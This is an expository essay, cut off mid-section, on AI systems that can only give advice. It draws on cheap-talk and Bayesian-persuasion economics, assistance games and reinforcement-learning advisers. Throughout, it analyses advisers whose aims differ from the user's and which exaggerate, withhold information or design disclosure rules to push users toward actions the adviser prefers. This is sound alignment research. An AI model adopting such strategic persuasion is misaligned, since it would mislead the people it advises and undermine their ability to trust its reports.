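# What a human and an AI can learn from each other when the AI can only give advice

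## An AI that can only give advice

An advisory AI is a system that can only send messages to people. It cannot move money, run a machine or hand anyone a pill, so it can change the world only through a person who receives a message and decides what to do. Examples include a medical chatbot that answers questions about a rash and a program that suggests the next step of a design to an architect.

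*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives an economic model of this arrangement. A better-informed sender sends a signal to a receiver, whose action then determines how well both of them fare. When the sender is an AI adviser, each round starts with a state, which is a fact about the world that matters for a decision and that the adviser knows more about than the human does. The adviser sends a message. The human reads it, perhaps changes her mind, and acts. The adviser then sees what she did, or gets a reply, and may learn something about what she wants. Saying that an adviser "wants" an action means only that it picks its messages to maximise some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes.

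Confining a very capable AI to giving advice is a recurring proposal in AI safety. According to *Oracle AI*, an entry on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle" for a superintelligent system that only answers questions. Such a system is appealing because it can't affect anything without a person's cooperation. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, and the danger may grow as people come to rely on its answers.

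### A decision about treatment

A small decision problem defines most of the terms. A person has to decide whether to take a treatment for an illness that she may or may not have. If she takes it while healthy, her loss is c, which covers side effects, money and lost time. If she leaves the illness untreated, her loss is 1−c. The right decision carries no loss. The number c lies between 0 and 1 and expresses her values. It is higher the more she dreads the side effects relative to the illness. The two losses can be scaled to add up to 1 because the decision depends only on their ratio.

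Let q be the probability she gives to being ill. If she takes the treatment, she pays c whenever she is healthy, so the expected cost is c(1−q). If she refuses it, she pays 1−c whenever she is ill, and the expected cost is (1−c)q. The two are equal when

c(1−q) = (1−c)q.

Multiplying out gives c − cq = q − cq, so q = c. Above that point, refusal has the higher expected loss, so she should treat when the probability of illness is at least c.

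Suppose c = 0.3 and one in five people with her symptoms has the illness. Her prior, the probability of illness she holds before any message, is then 0.2. Because this is below 0.3, she refuses treatment without advice, at an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Now suppose the adviser says "treat" to everyone who is ill and, through error or policy, to a quarter of those who are healthy. Among 100 such patients, 20 ill ones and 20 of the 80 healthy ones hear "treat". If she knows this rule, her posterior, the probability she holds after the message, should be 20/40 = 0.5 after "treat" and 0 after "don't treat". She therefore takes the treatment only when advised to. Her expected loss over both messages falls to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, because a fifth of all patients are healthy but take the treatment.

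A second patient has the same symptoms but c = 0.6. She also hears "treat" and moves to 0.5, and she is right to refuse. An adviser with complete information about the illness but none about c cannot determine which of the two women should take the pill.

### Messages that cost nothing

All this assumed that she knew how the adviser chooses its words. Usually she does not, and she cannot tell from the words alone. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines cheap talk as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. In the example, the adviser can say "treat" just as easily whether she is ill or healthy, the message obliges neither side to do anything, and she cannot check it against what the adviser knew.

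Farrell and Rabin argue that such messages can matter even though they don't affect payoffs directly, because people act on them and those actions affect payoffs. In their example, a firm called Rayco wants to place a worker, Sally, in either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but the firm considers the two equally likely. If each type of Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she tells the firm the truth and the firm believes her, because a lie would put her in the wrong job. But if one payoff changes so that a low-ability Sally also prefers the demanding job, both types would say their ability is high, and the firm would learn nothing from the message.

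The first conversation is stable because it is an equilibrium. An equilibrium consists of a rule for sending messages and a rule for acting on them, such that neither side gains by changing only its own rule. The listener's posteriors must also follow from the sender's rule by the laws of probability. Suppose the adviser in the treatment example knows the state and counts the patient's losses as its own. If it tells the truth and she believes it, neither loses anything. If it told an ill patient with c = 0.3 that she was healthy, both would lose 0.7, so it has no reason to lie.

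Suppose instead that the adviser belongs to a clinic that earns a fee for each treatment, so it has an incentive to say "treat" to everybody. Someone who understands this stays at her prior of 0.2 whatever she hears, and refuses treatment. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT that every equilibrium is of this kind when the sender always prefers the same one of two actions.

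In the theory, babbling is always an equilibrium, even between parties with identical aims. If Rayco ignores Sally, she has no reason to say anything informative. If her words carry no information, Rayco is right to ignore them and give her the undemanding job, which earns the firm 1.5 on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd for people who share a language. They argue that real listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They add that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. So a theorem about the most informative equilibrium gives an upper limit on what strategic talk can convey, but it takes experiments to find out how much people actually learn from an adviser.

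### Other ways to be believed

Cheap talk is one kind of signalling game. *Signaling Games* (2007), an encyclopedia entry, defines these as games in which an informed player chooses signals based on what she knows and an uninformed player chooses actions based on those signals. In costly signalling, the signal is persuasive because it takes effort or money to send. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, a degree can reveal high ability if a low-ability worker would not find it worth the effort to get one. Cheap talk, such as a sentence on a screen, takes no such effort.

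The same entry also describes games with verifiable information, where each type of sender has a signal that only that type can send. One example is a laboratory result that healthy blood cannot produce. An adviser that can attach such a result to its advice is no longer limited to cheap talk.

The third alternative is commitment, where the sender fixes a rule for which message follows which state before it learns the state. Suppose the clinic's adviser can publicly bind itself to the earlier rule of saying "treat" to all the ill and a quarter of the healthy. The patient's posterior after "treat" is then 0.5, so the patient with c = 0.3 accepts, and the clinic treats 40 patients in 100, compared with none under babbling. Without the binding, the adviser would gain by saying "treat" to the remaining healthy patients too. The patient would expect that, and her posterior would fall back to 0.2.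 Wolitzky draws the general lesson that a sender who can commit can bring about more outcomes, because following the rule no longer has to be in the sender's interest once it has seen the state. Commitment by the *listener* also widens the possibilities. She could promise in advance to act on messages in a certain way, which economists study as delegation.

It is unclear which side of this line an AI falls on. Its developers fix its weights before any patient types a question, so in that sense a rule exists in advance. But binding itself to a rule worked for the clinic only because the patient knew the rule, and a trained network does not come with a rule she can read.

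### Counting what a message tells

To compare advisers one needs a measure of how much a message tells. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no fact with probability q it is

−q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q),

which comes to 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a certainty and 0.72 for the patient's prior of 0.2. With the quarter-of-the-healthy rule, she hears "treat" with probability 0.4 and is left at even odds, 1 bit; otherwise she is certain that she is healthy, 0 bits. Her average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 bits. The average reduction, 0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32 bits, is the mutual information between the message and the state. Under babbling it is zero.

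The 0.32 bits is an average, and a single message can leave the patient less certain than before. The message "treat" raises her uncertainty from 0.72 bits to 1 bit. The average also doesn't measure how useful the advice is. The same advice lowers the expected loss by 0.08 for the patient with c = 0.3, but doesn't help the patient with c = 0.6, because she refuses treatment after either message, as she would have without advice.

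### What comes back

The adviser also learns from the human's response. If it knows that its message has brought her belief to 0.5 and she takes the treatment, it can infer that her c is at most 0.5, provided that she follows the threshold rule. If the adviser initially thought every value of c between 0 and 1 equally likely, her choice gives it 1 bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can convey.

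This kind of work is called value learning, which means building systems that learn what people want instead of having it programmed in beforehand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Nate Soares, explains that the work is needed because a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and its program may match human intentions poorly. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a more demanding version, which seeks a utility function that captures what humans care about. The function must be good enough that a machine optimising it would do better for people than they could do for themselves, whereas a machine that imitated their behaviour would at best match them.

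The usual starting point is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her behaviour by assuming that she behaves optimally or nearly so. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using this method unchanged. First, a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should not start trying to get coffee for itself. Second, an owner who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it less than she would by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare supplies are.

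Their remedy was the assistance game, in which a human and an AI share one goal that only the human knows at the start. In each round, both see the situation, act, and receive the same reward, computed from the human's values. This gives the human a reason to teach and the AI a reason to learn, although neither reason is written into the rules.

One of their examples shows that the behaviour that is best for someone acting alone need not be best when a learner is watching. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1−θ. She first makes two items; the robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52 and she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. A robot that takes this to mean she prefers paperclips makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that understands that this is a hint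 makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The example depends on how the robot interprets the hint. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the robot's posterior depends both on the action it saw and on the human's whole policy, meaning what she would have done if her values had been different. If a patient follows every recommendation, the adviser learns nothing about c when she takes the pill.

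The human's action must both benefit her and show the assistant what she wants, which makes good joint play hard to find. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for the repeated game. In the long run, the human and the assistant together earn at least 1−1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems that most theorists believe to be different, are the same.

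The assistant in that game acts, and it sees the reward that each pair of actions brings. An adviser does not act, so it cannot learn from how a person responds to its actions. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures they had in mind. At one point the assistant builds the walls too high. The player breaks a single block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. An adviser could have proposed the high walls, but if the player had said no, there would have been no walls for her to correct.

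De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, studied an assistant under almost exactly this restriction. It offers suggestions of the form "have you considered doing a?", and the person remains free to do something else. Its whole influence on events fits in one line:

P(next situation | advice) = Σ P(action | advice) × P(next situation | action),

where the sum runs over everything the person might do. The adviser can alter only the first factor. In their model she first picks the best action she can think of, then switches to the suggested one with a probability that rises with how much better it looks to her. If the two look equally good, she switches half the time. From her responses the assistant estimates both her reward function and her cognitive biases, the distortions in judgement that may lead her to refuse good advice. Suggestions that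 different kinds of people would answer differently teach it the most.

In simulations, this adviser earned the person more reward than systems that first elicited her reward function and then took over the decisions. A hybrid that could both advise and act did better still, but lost some of the safety that comes from her being able to refuse advice. Because the people were simulated, the results show what advice can achieve when the assistant has a suitable model of the person, but not how well such a model would fit a real person.

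Two questions follow for an AI that can only advise. How much can a person learn about the state from an adviser whose messages are free to send and not binding? And how much can the adviser learn about her values from her replies and choices, when its own messages have influenced them and she may have reasons to hide what she values?

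## Theory: how much one adviser with different aims can tell the human

An adviser can tell the patient everything if it shares her aims, and nothing if it wants treatment in every case. Most disagreements fall between these extremes, and Crawford and Sobel built their model for these intermediate cases. Its standard version replaces the yes-or-no treatment decision with a sliding scale and can be solved with school algebra.

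A patient needs some dose t of a drug, between 0 and 1. The adviser knows t. The patient doesn't, and considers every value equally likely. After hearing a message from the adviser, she takes a dose y. Her loss is (y − t)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The adviser's loss is (y − t − b)², so the adviser always wants her to take b more than she needs. Both know b, which is called the adviser's bias.

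With a squared loss, her best response to any message is the average of the right doses consistent with it. If she learns from a message only that t is between 0.2 and 0.4, she takes 0.3.

### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose the adviser reports t exactly and she takes the dose it reports. If b is 0.05 and the right dose is 0.40, the adviser can get the dose it wants by reporting 0.45 instead, so it exaggerates. If she expects this and subtracts 0.05, the adviser gains by adding 0.10, and if she subtracts 0.10, it gains by adding 0.15. No rule for reporting exact doses can last, because the adviser always gains by exaggerating more than she expects. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the same temptation for a presidential adviser who favours military intervention. He hides his leanings and tells the president that the conflict is very serious.

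Vaguer messages can still be credible. For any two doses that messages might lead her to choose, y₁ and a higher one y₂, the adviser prefers y₂ exactly when t + b is above the midpoint (y₁ + y₂)/2, because its loss is symmetrical around t + b. If it prefers y₂ at one value of t, it therefore also prefers y₂ at every higher value. So the values of t that lead to any one dose form an unbroken interval, and the adviser can report only which interval t lies in.

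The intervals can't all be tiny. At the boundary t between two neighbouring intervals the adviser must be indifferent, so

t + b = (y₁ + y₂)/2.

Since y₁ is the average of an interval that ends at t, it is at most t. So y₂ − y₁ is at least 2b, and only a limited number of doses that far apart fit between 0 and 1.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form under much more general assumptions about losses and priors. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

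### How wide the intervals are

Let the interval below the boundary t have width w and the one above it width w′. Because all values of t are equally likely, she takes the midpoint of whichever interval the adviser reports: t − w/2 or t + w′/2. The average of these two doses is t + (w′ − w)/4. Indifference requires this to equal t + b, so

w′ = w + 4b.

Each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. If two neighboring intervals were equally wide, an adviser at the boundary would always send the higher message. Widening the upper interval raises the dose that follows the higher message until the adviser no longer prefers it.

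With N intervals the widths are w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1:

Nw + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The lowest interval needs a positive width, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. For b = 0.05, N(N − 1) must be below 10, so there can be at most three intervals: N(N − 1) is 6 for three intervals and 12 for four.

With N = 3, the widths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, and the cuts are at about 0.133 and 0.467. She takes 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733, depending on the message. At the lower cut the adviser wants 0.183, exactly halfway between 0.067 and 0.300.

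The right dose determines the message, so the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the message. With probabilities of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, that is about 1.40 bits. The right dose falls in an interval of width w with probability w, and the average squared error within that interval is w²/12. Summing w³/12 over the three intervals gives an error variance of about 0.0159. Without advice she would take 0.5 every time, with an error variance of 1/12, or 0.0833, so the advice removes about four fifths of the error variance. Patients who need small doses benefit most. Everyone who needs more than 0.467 takes 0.733, which can be wrong by up to 0.267.

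The same arithmetic gives the most informative equilibrium for other biases:

| Bias b | Intervals | Information | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 bits | 0.0833 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.88 bits | 0.0308 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.40 bits | 0.0159 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 bits | 0.0033 |

Two intervals are possible only if the bias b is less than 0.25. At 0.25 the lower interval shrinks to nothing, and only babbling remains. When b is small, the number of intervals grows roughly as 1/√(2b). Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires the bias to fall to about a quarter of its value, and adds only about one bit to what the adviser can tell the human.

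Coarser equilibria also exist, one for every number of intervals up to the maximum, according to lecture slides from Columbia University. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the finest equilibrium before the adviser sees the state. In the dose example, the adviser's expected loss is always the patient's plus b², so the two rank the equilibria in the same order. Once the adviser has seen the state, it can prefer a coarser one. If the right dose is 0.45 and b is 0.05, the adviser wants 0.50, which is the dose the patient takes under babbling. The three-interval equilibrium leads to a dose of 0.30.

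### Starting a common language

Even when b = 0, babbling remains an equilibrium, as it did for Rayco and Sally. But neighbouring intervals then have equal widths, so any number of them is possible, and exact reports are an equilibrium too. Shared aims remove the upper limit on communication but don't determine how much takes place. For example, neither the human nor an adviser with the same aims gains by adopting a new code word for doses above 0.9 before the other does. People who already share English avoid this problem for ordinary statements, as Farrell and Rabin argued, but it returns for any signal without an agreed meaning, such as a confidence score on an unexplained scale.

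### Noise and extra rounds

The limits in the table hold for a single reliable message. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that an unreliable channel can do better. At b = 0.1, the best equilibrium without noise has one cut, at 0.3, and an error variance of 37/1200. Now suppose the channel replaces one message in 126 with a random one. The adviser uses one agreed word for doses between 0.04 and 0.32 and another for doses above 0.32. For doses below 0.04, it picks at random from all the remaining words.

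A garbled message now almost certainly looks like a report of a very low dose. She allows for this by taking 0.10 after such a report, although the right dose averages only 0.02 when the report is genuine. Because the adviser wants higher doses, this makes it willing to report that the right dose is very low. Three intervals become possible, and the error variance falls to 36/1200, even counting the garbled messages.

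That gain is small, but for biases between 0.25 and 0.5, noise allows some communication where a reliable channel allows none. Blume and colleagues also describe a 2004 result by Krishna and Morgan, who got a similar improvement by allowing more than one round of talk. The two sides exchange random messages that determine whether the adviser will say more later. Because the adviser dislikes this uncertainty, it reveals more at the start. Since people usually talk to an AI over several turns, the one-message limit probably understates how much an ideal conversation could convey.

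### When the human fixes her reading rule first

So far she has responded to each message in the way that was best for her at that moment. She can sometimes do better by committing in advance to take whatever dose the adviser names. The adviser will then name t + b, so her squared error will always be b². For b = 0.05 that is 0.0025, less than a sixth of the 0.0159 in the best equilibrium.

The promise has to be binding, because when she hears 0.45 she knows that the right dose is 0.40 and would like to take that. If the adviser expected her to, it would exaggerate more, and the honesty problem would return. At b = 0.25, obedience still gives a smaller error than babbling (0.0625 against 0.0833), but beyond a bias of about 0.29 she does better to ignore the adviser. The formula also leaves out that by promising to obey, she gives up the veto that made an advice-only system attractive.

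Vora and Kulkarni (2020), in *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, studied a related promise, in which the listener announces in advance how she will interpret each message and the sender then chooses its messages to suit itself. She wants to correctly identify as many states of the world as possible. When the sender has several equally good replies, she assumes it will choose the one worst for her.

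One of their examples can describe a patient whose right dose is none, half or full. The table gives the adviser's score for each way she might read its message, with the score for a correct reading set at 0.

| Right dose | She reads "none" | She reads "half" | She reads "full" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Half | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If she takes the adviser's word at face value, it says "half" when she needs nothing. When she needs half a dose, it is indifferent between saying "half" and "full", so it may say "full". It is certain to report her need accurately only when she needs a full dose.

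Now she announces that she will read "half" as "full". An adviser that knows she needs nothing can no longer get her to take a half dose, and it prefers no dose to a full one, so it tells the truth. She now takes the right dose when she needs none or a full one, but always takes too much when she needs half. Hearing "full" also leaves her unsure whether she needs a half or a full dose.

A graph shows why two is the most she can get. It has a point for each state, and a line joins two points if, in at least one of those states, the adviser would be at least as satisfied with her reading the other state as with her reading the true one. Here lines join none to half and half to full, but not none to full. A set of points with no lines between them is an independent set, and the size of the largest one is the graph's independence number, which is 2 here.

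Vora and Kulkarni proved that the number of states she can be sure of reading correctly equals the independence number. She can't be sure of reading both of two joined states correctly, because in one of them the adviser could send the message meant for the other without losing anything. She can reach the independence number by choosing a largest independent set and accepting only messages that name its members. The truth is then the adviser's best available message in each of those states. Accepting more messages gives the adviser more ways to lie and may leave her with fewer correct readings.

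### Many questions at once

When the adviser sees n separate cases, reports on all of them together and cares about its average score, the points of the graph become whole sequences of states. The nth root of the graph's independence number measures how many states per case the human can recover. Vora and Kulkarni call the limit of this root as n grows the information extraction capacity. If the capacity is C, she can recover roughly Cⁿ sequences, or log₂ C bits per case.

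Suppose each case is low, middle or high. The adviser scores 1 for every case the human reads too low and −4 for every case she reads too high. With a single case, the adviser gains only when she reads the state too low, so every pair of points is joined, the independence number is 1, and she learns nothing from the advice.

Suppose the adviser now has three cases, and the human accepts only reports that contain low, middle and high once each. There are six such orders. If the true sequence is one of them, any false report she would accept places at least one case too high. Such a lie would score the adviser at most 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, so it tells the truth. She can therefore distinguish six sequences, which is equivalent to about 1.82 states per case (the cube root of 6). With six cases and each state appearing twice, there are 90 acceptable reports, or about 2.12 states per case (the sixth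 root of 90). As the number of cases grows, this figure approaches 3, the most that three states allow, or 1.58 bits per case.

The capacity depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If the adviser lost only 1 for each case she read too high, its gain from replacing one sequence with another would equal its loss from the reverse swap. One of the two lies would therefore always leave it no worse off, so every pair of sequences would be joined, and the capacity would be 1 however many cases she bundled together.

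Capacity measures how fast the number of recoverable sequences grows as sequences get longer, so it can be high even when she is unlikely to read a given sequence correctly. Her rule covers 6 of the 27 possible sequences of three cases and 90 of the 729 sequences of six, so the share falls from 22 to 12 per cent even as the rate goes up.

The adviser's capacity is hard to calculate in general, because it includes as a special case the famously difficult problem of how many messages can pass through a noisy channel with no risk of error. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also used a graph for that problem, with lines joining the inputs that the channel can confuse. In one example, five states numbered 0 to 4 form a ring. The adviser loses nothing if the human mistakes a state for its neighbour, but loses 1 for any other mistake. For one case the independence number is 2. For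 two cases the human can recover five pairs: 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. Any two of these pairs differ in at least one position by more than one step around the ring, so the adviser would lose by swapping them. The capacity is √5, or about 2.24. If the channel between the adviser and the human is also noisy, the achievable rate is the lower of the adviser's capacity and the channel's.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The human must know the adviser's scores exactly, and the adviser must believe she will stick to her rule even when that means deliberately misreading a message. The bundling result also requires the adviser to care about its total score across cases. An AI that treats each conversation separately would have no reason to accept a loss in one for a gain in another.

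### Advisers trained by reinforcement learning

The theory so far doesn't cover how the two sides reach an equilibrium. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) puts a Q-learner in the adviser's place in the dose model. A Q-learner is a simple system trained by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and repeats those that earned high scores.

The right dose takes one of K evenly spaced values. The learner keeps a table that estimates, for each dose and message, the score that the message earns at that dose. After each round it moves the relevant entry a small step towards the score it has just received. It mostly sends the messages with the highest entries, but occasionally sends a random one. The patient knows how the learner currently chooses messages, including the random ones, and always responds with the dose that is best for her, without trying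 to teach the learner anything.

When aims agree, babbling doesn't last. Suppose all messages are equally common at every dose, and by chance one becomes slightly more common when the right dose is 0.9. On hearing it, she takes a little more than 0.5. That scores better when the right dose is 0.9 and worse when it is low, so the learner sends the message more often at 0.9 and less often at low doses. The message therefore comes to mean that the right dose is high.

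Calvano and colleagues proved which languages this process can settle on when randomness is low. In these languages, each message covers an unbroken run of doses, the middle dose has a message to itself, and neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one, which together guarantee a minimum level of welfare. For K = 21, the worst language these conditions allow has groups of one, two, three and four doses on each side of the middle. Its error variance is about 0.0018, against 0.0917 with no advice, so if learning settles, advice achieves at least 98 per cent of the possible benefit. Some starting points lead to this worst case, so the bound can't be improved. The bound approaches 100 per cent as K grows.

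The measure counts only information that changes her dose. If the adviser used one message for doses 0 and 1 and another for all other doses, the message would carry 0.45 bits when K = 21, but she would still take 0.5 after either message.

In 1,000 simulated runs that began with babbling, the learner reached between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent of the possible benefit. Runs that began with full honesty ended between 98.5 and 99.7 per cent, and none stayed fully honest. The random messages lead the learner away from full honesty. Because any message might be an accident, the human takes a slightly more cautious dose than the message suggests. The learner compensates by exaggerating, and the messages for extreme doses merge. The learner nearly always found full honesty when the randomness fell very slowly.

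The theorem shows that no stable language forms when the adviser's aims differ from the human's by a b greater than 1/(2(K − 1)), which is 0.025 for 21 doses. Learning could settle only close to an equilibrium of the dose model, and every such equilibrium is unstable for this learner. In some equilibria, the adviser uses several messages interchangeably for the same group of doses, and small random changes then give those messages different meanings. In the others, the adviser sends some messages only at random. Such a message gives her no information about the right dose, so she takes about 0.5. An adviser that sees a right dose near 0.5 − b wants her to take about 0.5, so it starts to use the message.

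In simulations with b at 0.1 and 0.2, the learner lumped the highest doses together. For each lower dose, it learned to use the word for a higher one, so the words' meanings kept shifting in a cycle. Yet both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which applies only when the adviser's rule is its best reply to how she reads its advice. The learner is always slightly behind, because by the time it finds a useful exaggeration, she has already discounted it.

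The gains above equilibrium come from simulations at those two biases, and no theorem guarantees them at other biases. They also depend on how the designers reduce randomness. Reducing it very slowly helped when aims agreed, but eventually made the adviser's results worse when aims differed. A designer who doesn't know whether the adviser's aims match the user's can't choose one schedule that is best for both cases.

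Other learning rules can give different results. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, studied two sides that repeatedly switch to their best reply to each other. Under certain conditions on the bias, the equilibrium with the most intervals is stable, so the two sides return to it after a small disturbance. The failure to settle is therefore a property of the Q-learner, with its random messages and gradual updates, and other advisers that learn may not share it. A language model has no table of doses and messages, so its behaviour has to be tested in experiments.

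The assumption that matters most for an AI adviser is probably how fast the patient learns. Calvano and colleagues extended their theorems to a patient who must learn the adviser's habits, as long as she learns much faster than the adviser changes. If she is slower, they suspect that the adviser will overcorrect against habits she has already dropped, and that the language could become more extreme or collapse into babbling. Users have time to learn how a model talks if its developers update it every few months, but they may not if it adapts to each user during a conversation.

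## Theory: when the human hides her values, hears several advisers or doubts their loyalty

In the dose model, the adviser knows how the patient will respond to every message. A real adviser is often unsure what the patient wants, and how much it tells her can depend on whether she reveals this. The effect is easiest to calculate for an adviser that can commit to a rule and wants her to take the treatment whatever the state, like the clinic's program with its fee for every treatment.

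### What it costs to reveal c

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, found the best rule for a sender of this kind. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report its full result honestly. The same numbers describe a patient who has a 30 per cent chance of being ill and whose c is 0.5. She takes the treatment if illness is at least as likely as health. Without advice she refuses it, and her expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

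A truthful adviser would get her to take the treatment 30 per cent of the time. The adviser can double that to 60 per cent by saying "treat" to everyone who is ill and to three in seven of the healthy. Of 100 such patients, 30 ill and 30 healthy ones then hear "treat". Their posterior probability of being ill is exactly 0.5, and all 60 accept. The 30 healthy patients who are treated lose 0.5 each and the others lose nothing, so the expected loss is again 0.15, the same as if she had never asked, even though she knows the adviser's rule and is right to follow the advice.

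Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that such a rule can give her any posteriors, as long as they average out to her prior when weighted by how often each occurs. If "treat" raises her posterior to q and the other message lowers it to 0, the adviser says "treat" with probability 0.3/q. A lower q lets it say "treat" more often, so it chooses the lowest q that still persuades her, which is c.

Now suppose the adviser thinks c is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.75. If it aims for a posterior of 0.5, it says "treat" 60 per cent of the time, but only the patient with c = 0.5 accepts, so it expects treatment 30 per cent of the time. If it aims for 0.75, it says "treat" 40 per cent of the time and either patient accepts, so it expects treatment 40 per cent of the time. It therefore aims for 0.75. Of 100 patients, 30 ill and 10 healthy ones now hear "treat", and the expected loss of the patient with c = 0.5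 falls to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

| What the adviser believes | Says "treat" | Information | Loss if c = 0.5 | Loss if c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 0 bits | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| c is 0.5 | 60% | 0.28 bits | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| c is 0.75 | 40% | 0.56 bits | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Either, equally likely | 40% | 0.56 bits | 0.05 | 0.075 |

The patient with c = 0.5 gains 0.10 from secrecy, while the patient with c = 0.75 gains nothing from it, or from this adviser in any case. Secrecy helps the first patient only if the adviser assigns enough probability to c = 0.75. If the adviser gives c = 0.5 a probability of s, it gets 0.6s by aiming for 0.5 and 0.4 by aiming for 0.75, so secrecy stops helping her once s is above two thirds.

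The table also illustrates Kamenica and Gentzkow's finding that the sender can reveal less when the two sides' preferences are closer together. The patient with c = 0.5 is closer to what the clinic wants than the patient with c = 0.75, but she gets half as much information if the adviser knows each patient's values.

The adviser also tends to stay ignorant of c. Under the rule it prefers, both patients accept after "treat" and refuse otherwise, so it learns nothing about c from their choices. Aiming for 0.5 would let it tell them apart, but would mean fewer treatments now.

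Asking the patient about her values doesn't help the adviser either. A patient with c = 0.5 who expects the adviser to use her answer will say it is 0.75. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) proved that when the receiver has only two actions and her payoff is linear in the state, as it is here, a sender can achieve as much with one disclosure rule for everybody as by asking receivers for their preferences and tailoring disclosure to their replies. This no longer holds with more than two actions, so an adviser that helps someone choose among several drugs may gain from a questionnaire that she is willing to answer truthfully.

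Guessing c too low hurts the adviser more than guessing it too high. Robertson modelled a judge who minds a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict, and found that the prosecutor can benefit from persuasion only if he doesn't underestimate this aversion. In the treatment example, an adviser that assumes c is 0.5 when it is 0.75 gets no treatments, while one that assumes 0.75 when it is 0.5 still gets 40 of a possible 60.

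So a person has reason to keep her values to herself, or to exaggerate her reluctance, when her adviser has other aims, but not when it shares her goal. How much an AI can learn about her values by asking therefore depends on its aims and on what she thinks they are.

### Speaking first, and speaking more often

Secrecy helped her because the adviser could commit in advance to a rule for what to tell her. If the clinic's program can't commit, and so can only offer cheap talk, its messages carry no information whatever c is, and secrecy doesn't help her. When the two sides' aims are closer, what she keeps private can matter even in cheap talk.

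Chen (2009), in *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information*, gave the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model some evidence of her own, such as a home test that points to a high or a low dose. She can tell the adviser the result before it speaks. Chen proved that, under mild conditions, no equilibrium exists in which she reports it truthfully. An adviser that prefers high doses reveals more when it thinks she already leans towards one, because each message then leads to a higher dose and it has less need to exaggerate. She therefore wants the adviser to believe that her test pointed to a high dose, whatever it showed, so the adviser can't trust her report. Her private information is about the state rather than her values, but the obstacle is the same as with c, because one answer gets her better advice whether or not it is true.

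Chen found that if she keeps the test result to herself, there are equilibria in which the adviser reports only whether the right dose is extreme or moderate. When it says "extreme", a patient whose test pointed high takes a lot and one whose test pointed low takes little. An adviser that knows the right dose is very high is fairly confident that her test pointed high too, so it is willing to risk her taking too little. But Chen cites a 2008 paper by Lai in which a listener with some private evidence can do worse than one with none, because the expert becomes less helpful.

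Longer conversations can get around some of these limits. *The art of conversation* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) uses an exchange of random messages to draw more information out of an expert. Chen describes work by Aumann and Hart (2003) on talk with no fixed last round, which can reach outcomes that no single message can. *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* lets the listener choose a test in each round, after hearing the sender's report on the previous one. Only the sender sees the results. A suitable sequence of tests keeps the sender honest at every step and lets the listener learn the state as precisely as she likes within part of its range. People who use an AI do something similar when they decide which scan or file it may look at.

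### Many yes-or-no questions

The patient with c = 0.5 gained nothing from an adviser that knew her values. Yachbes and Tardos (2026) asked in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* how much a person can gain from such an adviser when it advises on several questions at once. The state is a list of n yes-or-no facts. The human scores a point for each fact she guesses correctly, and the adviser scores a point each time she guesses "yes", whatever the truth. The adviser commits to a rule for giving advice before it sees all the facts.

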